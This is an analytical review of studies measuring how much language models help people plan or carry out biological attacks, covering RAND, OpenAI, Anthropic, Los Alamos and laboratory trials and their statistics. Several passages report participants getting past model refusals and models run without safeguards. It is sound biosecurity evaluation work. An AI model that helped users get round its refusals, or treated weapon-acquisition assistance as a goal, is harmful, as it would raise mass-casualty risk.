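Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments with nearly identical designs and got the same main results, so the results are unlikely to be due to chance. It is less clear how far they extend beyond ten-minute judgements about food.

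The proxy also could not measure uplift, because a condition without the AI has no AI decisions to predict. On the real task, people were right 46% of the time alone and 72% of the time with the AI's recommendations, an uplift ratio of about 1.6.

### Attention that the real task doesn't require

Buçinca and colleagues believe the proxy changed how much people thought about the explanations. Someone who has to predict an AI's decision needs to study its reasons. Participants rated the ingredient lists as more demanding than the pictures (2.94 against 2.79 out of 5) and may have preferred the pictures because they took less effort.

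Someone judging a meal can accept the AI's recommendation without reading its explanation. Buçinca and colleagues suspect that many participants did this with the ingredient lists, and that the lists may also have made the AI look more competent. If so, people trusted the lists more partly because they weren't examining them closely, which would also explain why they caught fewer errors. The proxy task failed because it made people attend to explanations that they would often ignore in the target task.

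A follow-up study weakly supports this account. Eleven people, mostly graduate students, did the real task while thinking aloud. Eight preferred the pictures, much like the participants in the proxy experiment, perhaps because talking about the explanations made them pay attention. But the sample was small, and these participants differed from the online ones in other ways. Neither online experiment measured attention directly. Researchers could test the account by recording how long people look at each explanation, or by requiring some of them to describe it before deciding.

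Uplift trials can also change people's attention. Students told to use an AI system all week may ask it questions they would otherwise have answered by guessing. The trial would then overstate how much the system helps someone who consults it only occasionally. But a determined attacker might check its answers more carefully than students with little at stake, in which case the trial would understate the effect.

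A proxy may leave out a stage where AI would help, or people may treat the AI's advice differently than they would in the target task. Either problem can occur without the other, so researchers should check for them separately. To find missing help, they can list the stages that the proxy omits and ask what an AI system could do at each one. To find a change in attention, they can leave one group free to ignore the system, instruct another to use it, and compare the uplift. They should also separately score the cases in which the system gives bad advice, because the overall average in the food experiment concealed the only significant difference in accuracy between the two kinds of explanation.

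## Written attack plans as a proxy for carrying them out

In many studies of biological misuse, participants write a plan, a laboratory procedure or answers to research questions. Experts score the documents, and researchers compare the scores of people with and without an AI system. Because nobody handles any materials, researchers can ask about weapons directly, which was not possible in the invented biology exercise. The argument that the results transfer to real attacks relies on step coverage. An attacker needs a plan, so an AI system that improves plans should also improve attacks, provided that planning is part of what makes attacks hard.

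### RAND's fifteen teams

RAND, an American research organisation, ran one of the first of these studies in 2023. *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) describes how 15 teams of three people played attackers and wrote operational plans.

Twelve of the teams formed the main experiment. For each of four scenarios, one team had only the internet, a second had the internet and a chatbot that RAND calls LLM A, and a third had the internet and another chatbot, LLM B. The teams had seven weeks, and each member could work up to 80 hours.

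Four biology experts and four security experts scored the plans from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless). Each expert scored a plan alone, discussed it with other experts, and then scored it again. A plan's viability was the square root of the product of its biological and operational scores, so a high score on one couldn't fully make up for a low score on the other.

Plans written with a chatbot scored an average of 3.30, compared with 3.52 for plans written without one (p = 0.64). Teams using LLM A did slightly better than the internet-only teams and teams using LLM B did worse, but neither difference was significant. None of the plans scored in the satisfactory range on RAND's scale.

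Mouton and colleagues write that the study could have detected a difference of about one point, and that detecting 0.22 points would take ten times the sample. Because the detectable difference shrinks with the square root of the sample size, it would actually take closer to twenty times the sample, or about 240 teams. Still, a rough 95% confidence interval, calculated from RAND's figures, runs from 1.2 points worse with a chatbot to 0.8 points better. Even at the top of that range, the average plan would score 4.3, which still means multiple flaws.

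The bigger difficulty is that the chatbots didn't always answer. LLM A refused many detailed questions, and one team using it said that it "defaulted to using Google instead". LLM B answered more readily, but its users sometimes needed four or five attempts to get an answer and then had to check it. Mouton and colleagues concluded that planning a biological attack lay beyond the models' "capability frontier". That doesn't follow for LLM A, because a model that refuses a question may still be capable of answering it. RAND measured the uplift from two chatbots with their safeguards on, so its result is weak evidence about what the same models could do for someone who had removed the safeguards.

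RAND added three more teams to one of the scenarios. Two had operational experience but little knowledge of biology or chatbots, and their plans came last and third from last. The third was skilled at getting around safeguards, and its plan scored 5.24, the highest. Judging by the chat logs, this seems to have come from careful reading of academic papers, not from the chatbot. The score was also inflated, because only four experts graded the plan and they skipped the discussion that lowered the other plans' scores by more than half a point on average. Taking half a point off both of the team's scores would put it at about 4.7, behind one of the main teams. Even so, who was on a team seems to have mattered far more than whether it had a chatbot.

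### OpenAI's hundred participants

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes a larger study of individuals, with 50 experts who had doctorates and laboratory experience and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. Half of each group had only the internet, and the other half also had GPT-4. The experts given GPT-4 used a research version that answers dangerous questions directly, while the students given it used the standard version.

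Participants spent a total of about three hours on five research tasks, one for each stage of creating a biological threat. Each task concerned a different biological agent, so that nobody would learn a complete route to a weapon. This precaution was sensible, but it meant the study couldn't test whether people can fit the stages together, which may be one of the harder parts.

| Group | Version of GPT-4 | Gain in accuracy (10-point scale) | Gain in completeness (10-point scale) | Conversations with a refusal |
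|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | Research version | 0.88 | 0.82 | about 1% |
| Students | Standard version | 0.25 | 0.41 | about 10% |

The experts may have gained more because they knew what to ask or because their model refused less, and the design can't separate the two explanations. The refusal figures also include a few technical errors. OpenAI points out that language models write at length, whereas people searching the internet don't always write down every detail they find, so some of the gain in completeness may be extra text rather than extra knowledge.

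None of these differences was statistically significant after OpenAI applied a Bonferroni correction, which sets a stricter threshold the more comparisons a study includes. Correcting for every combination of five measures, five tasks and two groups would lower the usual threshold from 5% to 0.1%. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that the gain in total accuracy would have been significant if it had tested nothing else. Critics focused on this, as Walsh (2024) recounts in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. Their criticism had merit, because the study was meant to answer one question, whether GPT-4 helps, and not fifty. OpenAI could have avoided the argument by naming total accuracy as the main measure before the study began.

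Walsh also thinks both organisations overstated their conclusions. RAND announced that language models don't increase the risk of an attack, but it had studied only plans. OpenAI wrote about uplift in "biological threat creation accuracy", but it had studied whether people could find information.

### Anthropic's ratios

Anthropic has run several trials of this kind with its Claude models. In the acquisition trials, participants had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had basic internet resources, and the others had Claude as well. According to Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025), the trial for the Claude 4 models used a version without safeguards and had groups of only 8 to 10 contractors. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans with a detailed rubric covering the key steps. In a later trial, Anthropic asked participants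 to reconstruct a virus and again reported a task score.

Vaccaro and colleagues list these uplift ratios (U) from Anthropic's system cards, the documents it publishes with new models:

| Trial | Sonnet 3.7 | Sonnet 4 | Opus 4 | Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acquisition plan, first trial | 2.1 | – | – | – |
| Acquisition plan, second trial | 1.5 | 1.7 | 2.5 | – |
| Virus reconstruction | 1.32 | – | 1.82 | 1.97 |

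In the acquisition trials, only the ratios of 2.1 and 2.5 were statistically significant. Sonnet 3.7's ratio differed between the two acquisition trials and was lower still on the virus task.

Groups this small could produce the gap between 2.1 and 1.5 by chance. Suppose nine people with AI average 52.5 points out of 100 and nine people without it average 25, so U is 2.1. If two of the people without AI had each scored 45 points higher, their group's average would be 35 and U would be 1.5. A trial with nine people per group has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the difference is at least about 1.4 standard deviations, which is very large.

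Comparisons between models within a trial are probably more reliable. If all the models in a trial share a control group, dividing one model's ratio by another's cancels the control group's score. By that calculation, people using Opus 4 scored about 1.7 times as high as people using Sonnet 3.7 on acquisition planning, and about 1.4 times as high on the virus task. The models ranked in the same order in both trials, but the size of the gap depends on the task. So these trials are more useful for ranking models than for showing whether one has crossed a fixed threshold.

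### From a ratio to a release decision

Anthropic assigns its models to AI Safety Levels, and higher levels require stronger safeguards. It has promised to determine, among other things, whether a model could "significantly help" individuals deploy weapons capable of mass harm.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet stayed at level 2 despite its ratio of 2.1, according to the forum post *Anthropic releases Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking*. Anthropic acknowledged in *Strategic warning for AI risk* that the model gave novices some uplift, but added that even the best plan written with its help contained critical mistakes that would make it fail in the real world.

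In its *System card* (2025) for the Claude 4 models, Anthropic could not rule out that Opus 4 gave the kind of help that calls for level 3 safeguards, and it released the model with those safeguards. But the Claude 4 models also made critical errors that, according to Anthropic, "would have prevented real-world success for many actors" (quoted in The Stack's *Claude 4 of blackmail bioweapons and bad code*).

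The ratios alone can't explain the different decisions, because 2.1 and 2.5 are closer together than the two estimates for Sonnet 3.7. Anthropic also relied on other evidence, including experts who tested Opus 4 and saw substantially more risk in parts of the acquisition process. Errors that stop many actors don't stop all of them. A fatal error in every plan is a good reason to delay safeguards if the developer must first show that a model is dangerous, but it is much weaker evidence if the developer must rule danger out, because somebody might notice the error and fix it.

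Anthropic counted the critical failures in plans written by participants in a virology trial of Claude Mythos Preview, a 2026 model. *RSP Evaluations*, an unofficial summary of the model's system card, reports an average of 4.3 critical failures with Mythos Preview, compared with 6.6 with the older Opus 4.6. Average scores ranged from 0.27 for the control group to 0.68 for an "agentic" setup of Mythos Preview. A typical plan had several critical failures and would not have worked as written, so a score of 0.68 does not mean that a plan was two-thirds of the way to working.

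### A high average with a fatal error

Suppose three people hand in plans, and experts grade ten steps of each plan from 0 to 10. A 0 means the step can't work, and a 7 means it works but wastes time and materials.

| Plan | Grades | Average | Steps before the first failure | Lowest grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna's | 0 on step 2, 10 on the rest | 9 | 1 | 0 |
| Ben's | 0 on step 9, 10 on the rest | 9 | 8 | 0 |
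| Carla's | 7 on every step | 7 | 10 | 7 |

Only Carla's plan would work, and it ranks last by average score. Counting the steps before the first failure ranks it first, but also makes Anna's plan look far worse than Ben's, even though each needs one correction. OpenAI used a similar rule for its accuracy score. Anyone who missed a preliminary step got no points for the more advanced steps in that category. Walsh objects that someone who made one early mistake would score about the same as someone who knew nothing.

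RAND's formula gives lopsided plans a lower viability score than an ordinary average would. A team using LLM A scored 4.50 for operations but only 1.25 for biology, so its plan got a viability of 2.37 instead of 2.88. The penalty is limited, though, because RAND's scale starts at 1. A plan with hopeless biology (1) and flawless operations (9) would get a viability of 3, not far below the average plan in the study. If the scale started at 0, a plan with the lowest biology score would get a viability of 0 however good its operations were.

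The same problem affects the uplift ratio. Suppose that people without AI get five of the ten steps right on average and people with AI get eight, so U is 1.6. If mistakes are independent and each step is equally hard, about 0.1% of the plans written without AI will be fully correct (0.5¹⁰), compared with 10.7% of the plans written with it (0.8¹⁰). The AI system has made a fully correct plan 110 times as likely. But if each person gets either every step right or every step wrong, fully correct plans also rise by a factor of 1.6. And if the AI system gives all its users the same wrong answer on one step, none of them will write a fully correct plan, so they will do worse on this measure than people without AI.

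Regulators can't work out from a ratio of average scores how much AI raises the chance of a workable plan, so developers should also publish the share of plans with no fatal error. In small trials this share may be zero in every group, so it also helps to count the critical failures, as Anthropic did for Mythos Preview.

### After the plan is written

How much it helps to cut a plan's critical failures from 6.6 to 4.3 depends on how well people find and fix mistakes once they start work. If they have an even chance of fixing each failure, a plan with 6.6 failures succeeds about 1% of the time and a plan with 4.3 about 5% of the time, a fivefold increase. If they fix nine failures in ten, the plans succeed about 50% and 64% of the time, a much smaller relative increase. A trial that ends with the written plan can't show which rate of fixing failures is more realistic.

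These studies leave out several things besides correcting errors. Someone carrying out a plan also has to obtain the materials, and a grader can judge whether that part of the plan looks sensible but not whether a supplier would refuse to sell to them. They also need practical laboratory skills and have to keep going for months, perhaps after repeated failures, whereas OpenAI's participants worked for about three hours, Anthropic's for up to two days and RAND's for at most 80 hours each.

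These omissions make written plans overstate the chance of success, but they can make the uplift ratio either too high or too low, as with any proxy that omits a stage. Suppose 10% of people without AI and 20% of people with it write a workable plan, so U is 2 for planning.

| Workable plans that succeed, without AI | Workable plans that succeed, with AI | Overall success | U for the whole attack |
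|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 0.5% and 1% | 2 |
| 5% | 10% | 0.5% and 2% | 4 |
| 5% | 2.5% | 0.5% and 0.5% | 1 |

In the second row, the AI system also helps with practical problems. In the third, some of the people who relied on it don't understand their own plans well enough to carry them out. The planning ratio is right only in the first row, where AI makes no difference after the planning stage.

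The evidence that planning is the hard part of an attack is weak. OpenAI was surprised by how easily its participants found dangerous information online, and suggested that a lack of laboratory access and relevant expertise was more likely to hold attackers back. Mouton and colleagues expect execution to be harder than planning, and cite a database in which only 36 of 209,706 terrorist attacks over 50 years used a biological weapon, though that could also reflect a lack of interest in such weapons. If execution is the main obstacle, written plans measure help with an easier step.

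Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, argue instead that safety assessments put too much weight on hands-on knowledge as a barrier, and that models can already guide motivated users through developing a weapon. If so, a written plan is a better proxy than it seems. But both sides would expect a capable model to give good written guidance. They disagree about what people can do with it, which only trials with physical materials can test.

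### Long-Form Tasks

Human trials are slow, and even those in which participants only write plans are expensive. The UK AI Security Institute has therefore tried testing models without human participants. *Long-Form Tasks*, by Pencharz, Flesch and Sandbrink, describes tests in which a model writes detailed instructions for a scientific project and another model grades them with a rubric written by experts. In one harmless example, the model has to explain how to make a petunia resistant to a pesticide without letting the modification spread to other plants.

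The grader gives two scores. The first is an end-to-end score from 0 to 10. The grader goes through the rubric in order and stops at the first level whose requirements the instructions don't meet. A score of 5 or more counts as feasible. The second score gives partial credit for everything the instructions get right, even after a fatal omission. Reporting both is a good way to handle the problem with Anna's and Ben's plans, since a large gap between the two scores suggests that a few corrections could make the plan work.

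On the petunia task, the grader judged 86% of the answers from OpenAI's o1-preview, a 2024 model, to be feasible. But when human experts checked a small sample of the answers it had passed, they lowered the scores of more than 70%. The grader had often accepted a generic component where the rubric required the model to name a specific one. Pencharz and colleagues ask whether naming a specific component affects the chance of success, so the grader may have been too lenient or the rubric too strict. Persaud, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Grading for Efficiently Evaluating the Dual-Use Biological Capabilities*, found that a model could write relevant instructions for common laboratory procedures, but they wanted a more rigorous study of their automated grader's accuracy.

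After several rounds of revision, the institute's automated grades correlated strongly with experts' grades, which shows that a machine can learn to mark a document roughly as an expert would. But *Long-Form Tasks* doesn't compare the grades with the results of human trials, so it doesn't show that people do better work with the models that get high marks. The institute has run several such trials and could make the comparison by testing the same models both ways. Pencharz and colleagues consider the tasks helpful proxies for trials in which people submit text, but say it's unclear how useful they are as proxies for laboratory trials, because writing instructions involves no trial and error.

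Researchers who want to use the automated grades to predict laboratory results have to compare the two directly, because checking the two links separately would not be enough. Suppose that, across many models, the grades have a correlation of 0.7 with uplift in written trials, and uplift in written trials has a correlation of 0.7 with uplift in the laboratory. The correlation between the grades and laboratory uplift could still be anything from about −0.02 to 1.

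One of the institute's ideas for improving the tasks is to score a model by how many hints it needs to produce a perfect answer. A second model that can see the rubric would give it a small hint whenever it got stuck, which would be closer to how people correct mistakes. Researchers could use the same measure in a human trial, with an expert giving the hints. If people with AI needed two hints to fix their plans and people without it needed nine, that would be better evidence of their chances of success than a difference in average scores, although someone working in secret might have nobody to ask.

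## Biology question sets and laboratory exercises

In 2026, two groups of researchers published measurements of how much language models help novices with biology, and their results were very different. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, by Zhang, Knight and colleagues, novices answered questions on a computer, and those with models did far better than those without. In a study by Hong and colleagues, novices did harmless laboratory work, and about as many completed the main sequence of tasks with models as without.

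Both groups worried that a model could help an untrained person make a dangerous virus, but they chose different proxies. Biologists call work done entirely on a computer "in silico" and work done by hand with physical materials "wet-lab".

### Eight sets of questions

Zhang and colleagues used eight sets of biology problems. Ten people, mostly from the humanities and social sciences, worked on 206 questions from six of the sets over two months. They alternated between questions where they could use language models and questions where they had only ordinary internet search. Another 47 people, who had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program, worked on the longer problems in the other two sets. Most did a single problem, either with models or without. The time limit was 90 minutes for most questions and 13 hours for the longest problem.

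| Problems | Score without AI | Score with AI | Uplift ratio (U) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 5.1% | 27.7% | 5.4 |
| Practical work with human pathogens | 10.4% | 41.3% | 4.0 |
| One of three programming tasks | 16.7% | 77.8% | 4.7 |
| Long virology design problem | 58.2% | 53.4% | 0.9 |

Across all eight sets, they report that novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices without them (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), but 4.16 is an odds ratio. It compares the odds of a correct answer, which are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* repeats the figure as a "4.16-fold" uplift, while cautioning that such tests have limits. Accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, so the uplift ratio is about 3.4. The two measures are close when correct answers are rare and differ more as they become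 common. If novices had started at 50%, an odds ratio of 4.16 would have taken them to 81%, an uplift ratio of only 1.6.

The scoring also makes the ratios larger. In three of the sets, participants had to pick out every correct statement from a list, and one mistake made the whole answer wrong. Suppose a list has six statements and people judge each one independently. A score of 5.1% then means judging about 61% of the statements correctly, and a score of 27.7% means judging about 81% correctly. The same improvement gives an uplift ratio of 5.4 for whole questions and 1.3 for single statements. Zhang and colleagues also counted the changes each answer needed to be correct, and people with models did better on that measure too. So the models clearly helped, but the size of the uplift depends on what counts as a success.

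Ten novices answered all the questions in six of the eight sets, and having them answer more questions shows more about those ten than about novices in general. Some participants also had experience testing language models, which most novices don't have.

### Experts, and models on their own

Zhang and colleagues had expert scores for four of the sets, and novices with models beat the experts on three, including virology troubleshooting, where the experts scored 22.2%. The experts could use any resource except language models and colleagues, but they had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, while the novices had up to 90. The result shows that a novice with a model and plenty of time can outscore a hurried expert on written questions. Showing more than that would require a comparison with equal time limits.

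Models working alone often did even better than novices who used them. On a set of molecular biology questions, the models scored 49.2% and the assisted novices 25.3%. On another set, LAB-Bench, the scores were 60.5% and 42.2%. The novices apparently got only part of the help the models could offer, perhaps because they asked poor questions or rejected good answers. Those who deferred more to the models tended to do better.

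The main exception was Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions. Novices with models scored 27.8% on it, and the best model alone scored 21.1%. Some participants found its questions posted online in full, so this result is weak evidence that novices with models do better than models alone.

These results suggest that tests without human participants can overstate what a novice would achieve with the same model, even before any laboratory work begins.

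Only the long virology problem showed no uplift. It was about reverse genetics, the technique of producing a virus from a known genetic sequence. Hong and colleagues' laboratory tasks were meant to represent the same technique. So the in silico problem closest in subject to the laboratory trial gave roughly the same result as the trial.

The likely reason is that Zhang and colleagues gave every participant the key scientific paper at the start. The result is what we would expect if models help novices mainly by finding information. But only about 15 people attempted the problem, and the researchers accidentally left a required instruction out of the human version. This explanation is worth testing directly by giving the paper to only half the participants and having the rest find it themselves.

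Zhang and colleagues also report that 89.6% of participants with models showed no sign of difficulty getting past safeguards, and conclude that safeguards hardly reduce misuse. That is a strong conclusion to draw from what participants happened to write about their work. Many of the questions may also have looked like ordinary virology, which would have given the models little reason to refuse.

### Eight weeks in a laboratory

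Hong and colleagues ran their trial in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. They randomly assigned 153 people with almost no laboratory experience to work with the internet alone or with the internet and language models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The participants, most of them undergraduates, attended up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They got a goal for each task but no instructions, and had to choose materials from an inventory that included irrelevant items. The staff who assessed their work did not know who had used a model.

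Hong and colleagues chose five tasks because together they model the steps of a reverse-genetics workflow. They treated three of them (cell culture, molecular cloning and virus production) as the core sequence essential to producing a virus. The other two were micropipetting (measuring out very small volumes of liquid), which was a preliminary skill, and measuring RNA, which was a later check. Every task used harmless materials, and the researchers kept the tasks biologically unconnected so that nobody would carry out a complete project.

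The counts below follow from the published differences and ratios.

| Task | Internet only (76 people) | With models (77 people) | Uplift ratio (U) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Micropipetting | 59 (78%) | 63 (82%) | 1.05 |
| Cell culture | 42 (55%) | 53 (69%) | 1.25 |
| Molecular cloning | 14 (18%) | 12 (16%) | 0.85 |
| Virus production | 9 (12%) | 14 (18%) | 1.54 |
| RNA measurement | 5 (7%) | 8 (10%) | 1.58 |
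| Core sequence | 5 (6.6%) | 4 (5.2%) | 0.79 |

None of these differences was statistically significant, although cell culture came close (p = 0.059). Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, 80% of those with models succeeded at cell culture, compared with 63% of those without, and this difference was significant. People with models also succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner.

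Because so few people finished the harder tasks, Hong and colleagues fitted a statistical model to all five tasks together after seeing the results. They estimated that language models raise success on a typical task of this kind by a factor of about 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They also divided four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps, and the completion rate was higher in the AI group for 21 of them. This count overstates the strength of the evidence, because anyone who reaches the fourth step of a task has also completed the first three. A separate analysis of how far people got put the probability that language models helped at between 81% and 96%, depending on the task.

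The models probably helped a little, but the trial can't show whether they helped anyone complete the whole sequence. Hong and colleagues list several reasons not to conclude more from it. Participants didn't have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, the cloning task was simpler than real cloning, and nobody had to combine the tasks into one project. People could also choose which tasks to attempt, and some tasks became available later than others, so the results for individual tasks partly reflect how people spent their time.

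### The Los Alamos pilot

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, a much smaller study, shows how strongly the ratio can depend on when researchers stop counting. Researchers at Los Alamos National Laboratory asked ten employees with no laboratory experience to make bacteria produce a harmless protein. Five could use only the internet, and the other five could also use OpenAI's o1 model. The work took three days, and anyone who failed could try once more.

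| Measure of success | Internet only | With model | Uplift ratio (U) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished on the first attempt | 1 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 3.0 |
| Finished within two attempts | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 1.3 |
| Final test detected the protein | 2 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 1.5 |

The numbers are far too small to estimate an effect, and experts helped participants who got stuck, so the control group's results don't show what novices can do alone. But the drop from 3.0 to 1.3 illustrates how a model that mainly saves time or failed attempts will seem very useful when the deadline is short and much less useful when people can keep trying. Its apparent benefit in an eight-week trial may not match its benefit to an attacker with a year.

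On the first attempt, nine of the ten people passed day one, four of those nine passed day two, and all four passed day three. Most of the difference between the groups arose on day two, when three of the five people with the model passed, compared with one of the four without it.

The Los Alamos researchers argue that future studies should divide a procedure into segments that everyone attempts, including people who failed the previous one. This would show which kinds of work a model helps with. In the pilot, the people who failed day two did not reach day three on that attempt, so the perfect record on day three is weak evidence of how hard it was.

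In Hong and colleagues' trial, participants had to succeed at cell culture before attempting virus production, so the uplift ratio of 1.54 for virus production includes any help with cell culture. Among those who had succeeded at cell culture, 14 of 53 people with models (26%) and 9 of 42 without (21%) went on to produce the virus, a ratio of about 1.2. But this comparison is no longer random, because the people who got through cell culture with a model's help may have been less able than those who got through without it. If the researchers had given everyone healthy cells, they could have measured uplift in virus production alone while keeping the comparison random.

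The pilot's researchers also recommend choosing a procedure that almost nobody in the control group can complete. That seems wrong for a trial that counts completions. Hong and colleagues used such a procedure, and with five successes in the control group, they could barely estimate an uplift ratio. It would be better to use segments that perhaps a third to a half of the control group can complete, plus a few harder ones to detect a new capability.

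### Why the two proxies disagree

The age of the models explains very little, because both studies used o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4. If anything, the laboratory participants had slightly better models, since GPT-5 became available to them during the trial.

Low statistical power explains part of the gap. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. At the control group's actual success rate, they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, so they could easily have missed a modest benefit.

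But the laboratory study would probably have detected a benefit as large as the one in the question sets. If models had multiplied the odds of completing the core sequence by 4.16, about 17 of the 77 people with models would have finished, but only four did. A rough 95% interval for the odds ratio, calculated from the counts, runs from 0.2 to 3.0. Allowing for the uncertainty in both studies, a gap this large between their results would arise by chance only about 2% of the time.

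Another possible explanation is a floor effect, which occurs when a task is so hard that almost everyone fails whatever help they have. This probably affected the core sequence. It can't be the whole explanation, since more than half the control group succeeded at cell culture, and the odds ratio there was still only about 1.8 (roughly 0.9 to 3.5). On the question sets, novices without models scored only about 5% overall, yet models helped them a great deal. A model can help if it supplies what people lack, and a low success rate alone isn't enough to tell whether it can.

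Many biologists would say that novices in the lab lack tacit skill, which people learn by practice and find hard to put into words. Participants in both groups of the laboratory trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource. This fits this explanation, because a video can show a movement that text describes poorly.

The results for individual tasks fit this explanation less well. Hong and colleagues had expected cell culture to depend heavily on tacit skill, yet more than half the novices managed it without a model, and it showed the clearest sign of uplift. People with models did worse only on cloning, where much of the difficulty was with information. The models often suggested wrong sequences and materials. People with models submitted their first request for materials sooner, but they were no quicker to request the right ones.

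So the models seem to have failed on cloning partly because their answers were wrong, and a test of cloning knowledge might have revealed this without a laboratory. But the test would have to resemble the actual task, because choosing the correct answer from a list is easier than designing something from scratch, and a general biology score can hide weakness in the one skill a project needs.

How people used the models could also explain part of the gap. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may not recognise a wrong answer or know what to ask next. In the laboratory, 40% of people with models never uploaded an image for analysis, even though much of the work involved judging how something looked. People with models lost faith in them over the eight weeks, while people without models became more confident that models would have helped.

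People who used the models more were not significantly more likely to succeed at cell culture. This is weak evidence about whether better use would help, because people who are struggling may ask more questions. Deferring to a model helps when the model is usually right, as on many of the question sets, but it would have hurt people on cloning.

The existing data therefore rule out the age of the models as an explanation, and they make it unlikely that low statistical power fully explains the result. They can't distinguish a lack of tacit skill from poor use of the models. Researchers could test this by having a trained technician follow each novice's written instructions exactly. If the technician succeeded where the novice had failed, the novice lacked the practical skill. If the technician failed too, the instructions were wrong, and researchers could then check whether a skilled user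 would have got better ones from the same model.

The studies also paid participants differently. Zhang and colleagues paid most of the people answering written questions by the hour, without a performance bonus, and let them stop once they felt they were making no progress. Hong and colleagues paid a bonus to people who completed the trial protocol. A discouraged control group might give up sooner, which would exaggerate uplift on the questions. Giving the same people both kinds of task would remove this difference and show whether those who gain most from a model on written questions also gain most in the laboratory, but nobody seems to have done this. As with surrogate endpoints in medicine, though, researchers would need to repeat the comparison with several models to learn whether a model that gives more uplift on questions also gives more in the laboratory.

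### Objections to the laboratory trial

All the participants in Hong and colleagues' trial were novices, so the result is reasonable evidence about novices but almost no evidence about anyone else. A model might help someone with a biology degree more, because that person could ask better questions and notice more of its mistakes, but experienced people also need less help. In OpenAI's written trial, experts gained more than students, though the experts also used a version of GPT-4 that refused less often. Hong and colleagues found no sign that people with more biology experience benefited more, but their participants had so little experience that the comparison was unlikely to detect such a difference.

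The participants could also use only general chatbots from three companies, and they couldn't study the tasks outside the sessions or ask anyone for help. Hong and colleagues mention newer systems designed for biology that make fewer errors in sequence analysis, which is where the chatbots' help was poor. With such a system, uplift on cloning could be much larger. Help from a knowledgeable friend, by contrast, would have raised success in both groups and might have left less for the model to add. The trial was therefore a good imitation of one isolated person with a chatbot, but Hong and colleagues say that it may not be appropriate as an estimate of the worst case.

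The objection that safeguards held the models back is much weaker here than for RAND's study of written plans. Hong and colleagues arranged for the models to run without safety classifiers, the separate filters that block dangerous exchanges. Their training might still have made the models refuse some requests, but the tasks were harmless, and the difficulties participants reported were mostly wrong or unhelpful answers.

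The most serious limitation is now the trial's age. As of October 2026, nobody seems to have published a laboratory trial with models released that year, or one with experienced biologists as participants. Models have improved quickly since the summer of 2025, and a better model could avoid the errors that hampered cloning. Hong and colleagues' result should therefore not reassure anyone about current models. Repeating the tasks with new models and a new control group would be more useful than designing another trial, because researchers already know roughly how hard each task is.

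### How uplift adds up over several steps

Even a small benefit on each task could matter a great deal if a project has many of them. If a project requires every step, and success at one step doesn't affect the chance of success at another, the uplift ratio for the whole project is the product of the ratios for the steps. With five steps and a ratio of 1.4 at each, that gives

1.4 × 1.4 × 1.4 × 1.4 × 1.4 ≈ 5.4

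So a model that looks only modestly helpful in a trial of single tasks could make the whole project more than five times as likely to succeed. The invented figures below show how much this depends on the assumptions. In each row, 50% of people without AI and 70% with AI succeed at each of the five steps.

| Assumption | Overall success without AI | Overall success with AI | Uplift ratio (U) |
|---|---|---|---|
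| Five independent steps | 3.1% | 16.8% | 5.4 |
| A sixth step that one person in 1,000 can do, with or without AI | 0.003% | 0.017% | 5.4 |
| A sixth step on which AI lowers success from 50% to 10% | 1.6% | 1.7% | 1.1 |
| Five steps, and the same people succeed at all of them | 50% | 70% | 1.4 |

The second row shows the main weakness of step coverage. Suppose researchers test the first five steps and miss the sixth. They correctly report that AI multiplies success by 5.4, but almost nobody completes the whole task with or without AI. A regulator who saw only the ratio would be alarmed, and one who saw that people with AI completed the five tested steps 16.8% of the time would be even more alarmed. Conversely, if a new model made the sixth step easy, the danger would increase enormously, but the results on the five tested steps would not change.

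Hong and colleagues' tasks omit steps such as obtaining materials, setting up a laboratory and making the separate parts work together. The trial does not show how hard these steps are for novices or how much a model would help with them. Leaving them out was right for safety and cost, but neither the 5.2% nor the factor of 1.4 is an estimate for a whole project.

The last row of the table seems closer to what happened in the trial than the first. In the control group, 14 of 76 people succeeded at cloning and nine at virus production. If success at one had been unrelated to success at the other, one or two people would have managed both, but at least five did, since five completed the core sequence. In the group with models, the expected number was about two, and at least four people did both. Some participants were more able or more persistent than others, and they tended to succeed at everything.

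Multiplying the uplift ratios for individual tasks is therefore misleading. Cubing 1.4 would give a ratio of about 2.7 for the three core tasks, but Hong and colleagues estimate 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35, using a statistical model that allows for differences in skill between people.

Multiplying the ratios also magnifies their errors. If the true ratio at each of five independent steps were 0.74, the lower end of the interval for a typical task, the project would be less than a quarter as likely to succeed with AI. At the upper end, 2.62, it would be about 123 times as likely. A ratio of 1.4 is also impossible at any step where more than 71% of people succeed without AI. To find the effect on a sequence, researchers should measure how many people complete it, and use the separate steps to explain the result.

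### Deriving questions from a breakdown of the threat

Researchers need a list of all the steps in an attack before they can find the ones a question set doesn't cover. Ackerman, Behlendorf and colleagues (2025), in *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models*, describe a systematic way to make this list and turn it into test questions. They think most existing question sets are long lists with no clear connection to what an attacker would have to do, so a model with a low overall score could still explain how to complete one crucial task.

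Ackerman and colleagues' framework, which so far covers only threats from bacteria, divides the threat into nine categories of activity and 27 smaller elements. Ten biosecurity experts reviewed this structure and listed 117 tasks an attacker might do. They marked each task as essential or merely useful, and noted whether it applied to every route or only to some. Ackerman and colleagues share the full list only with vetted users, because an attacker could use it as a plan.

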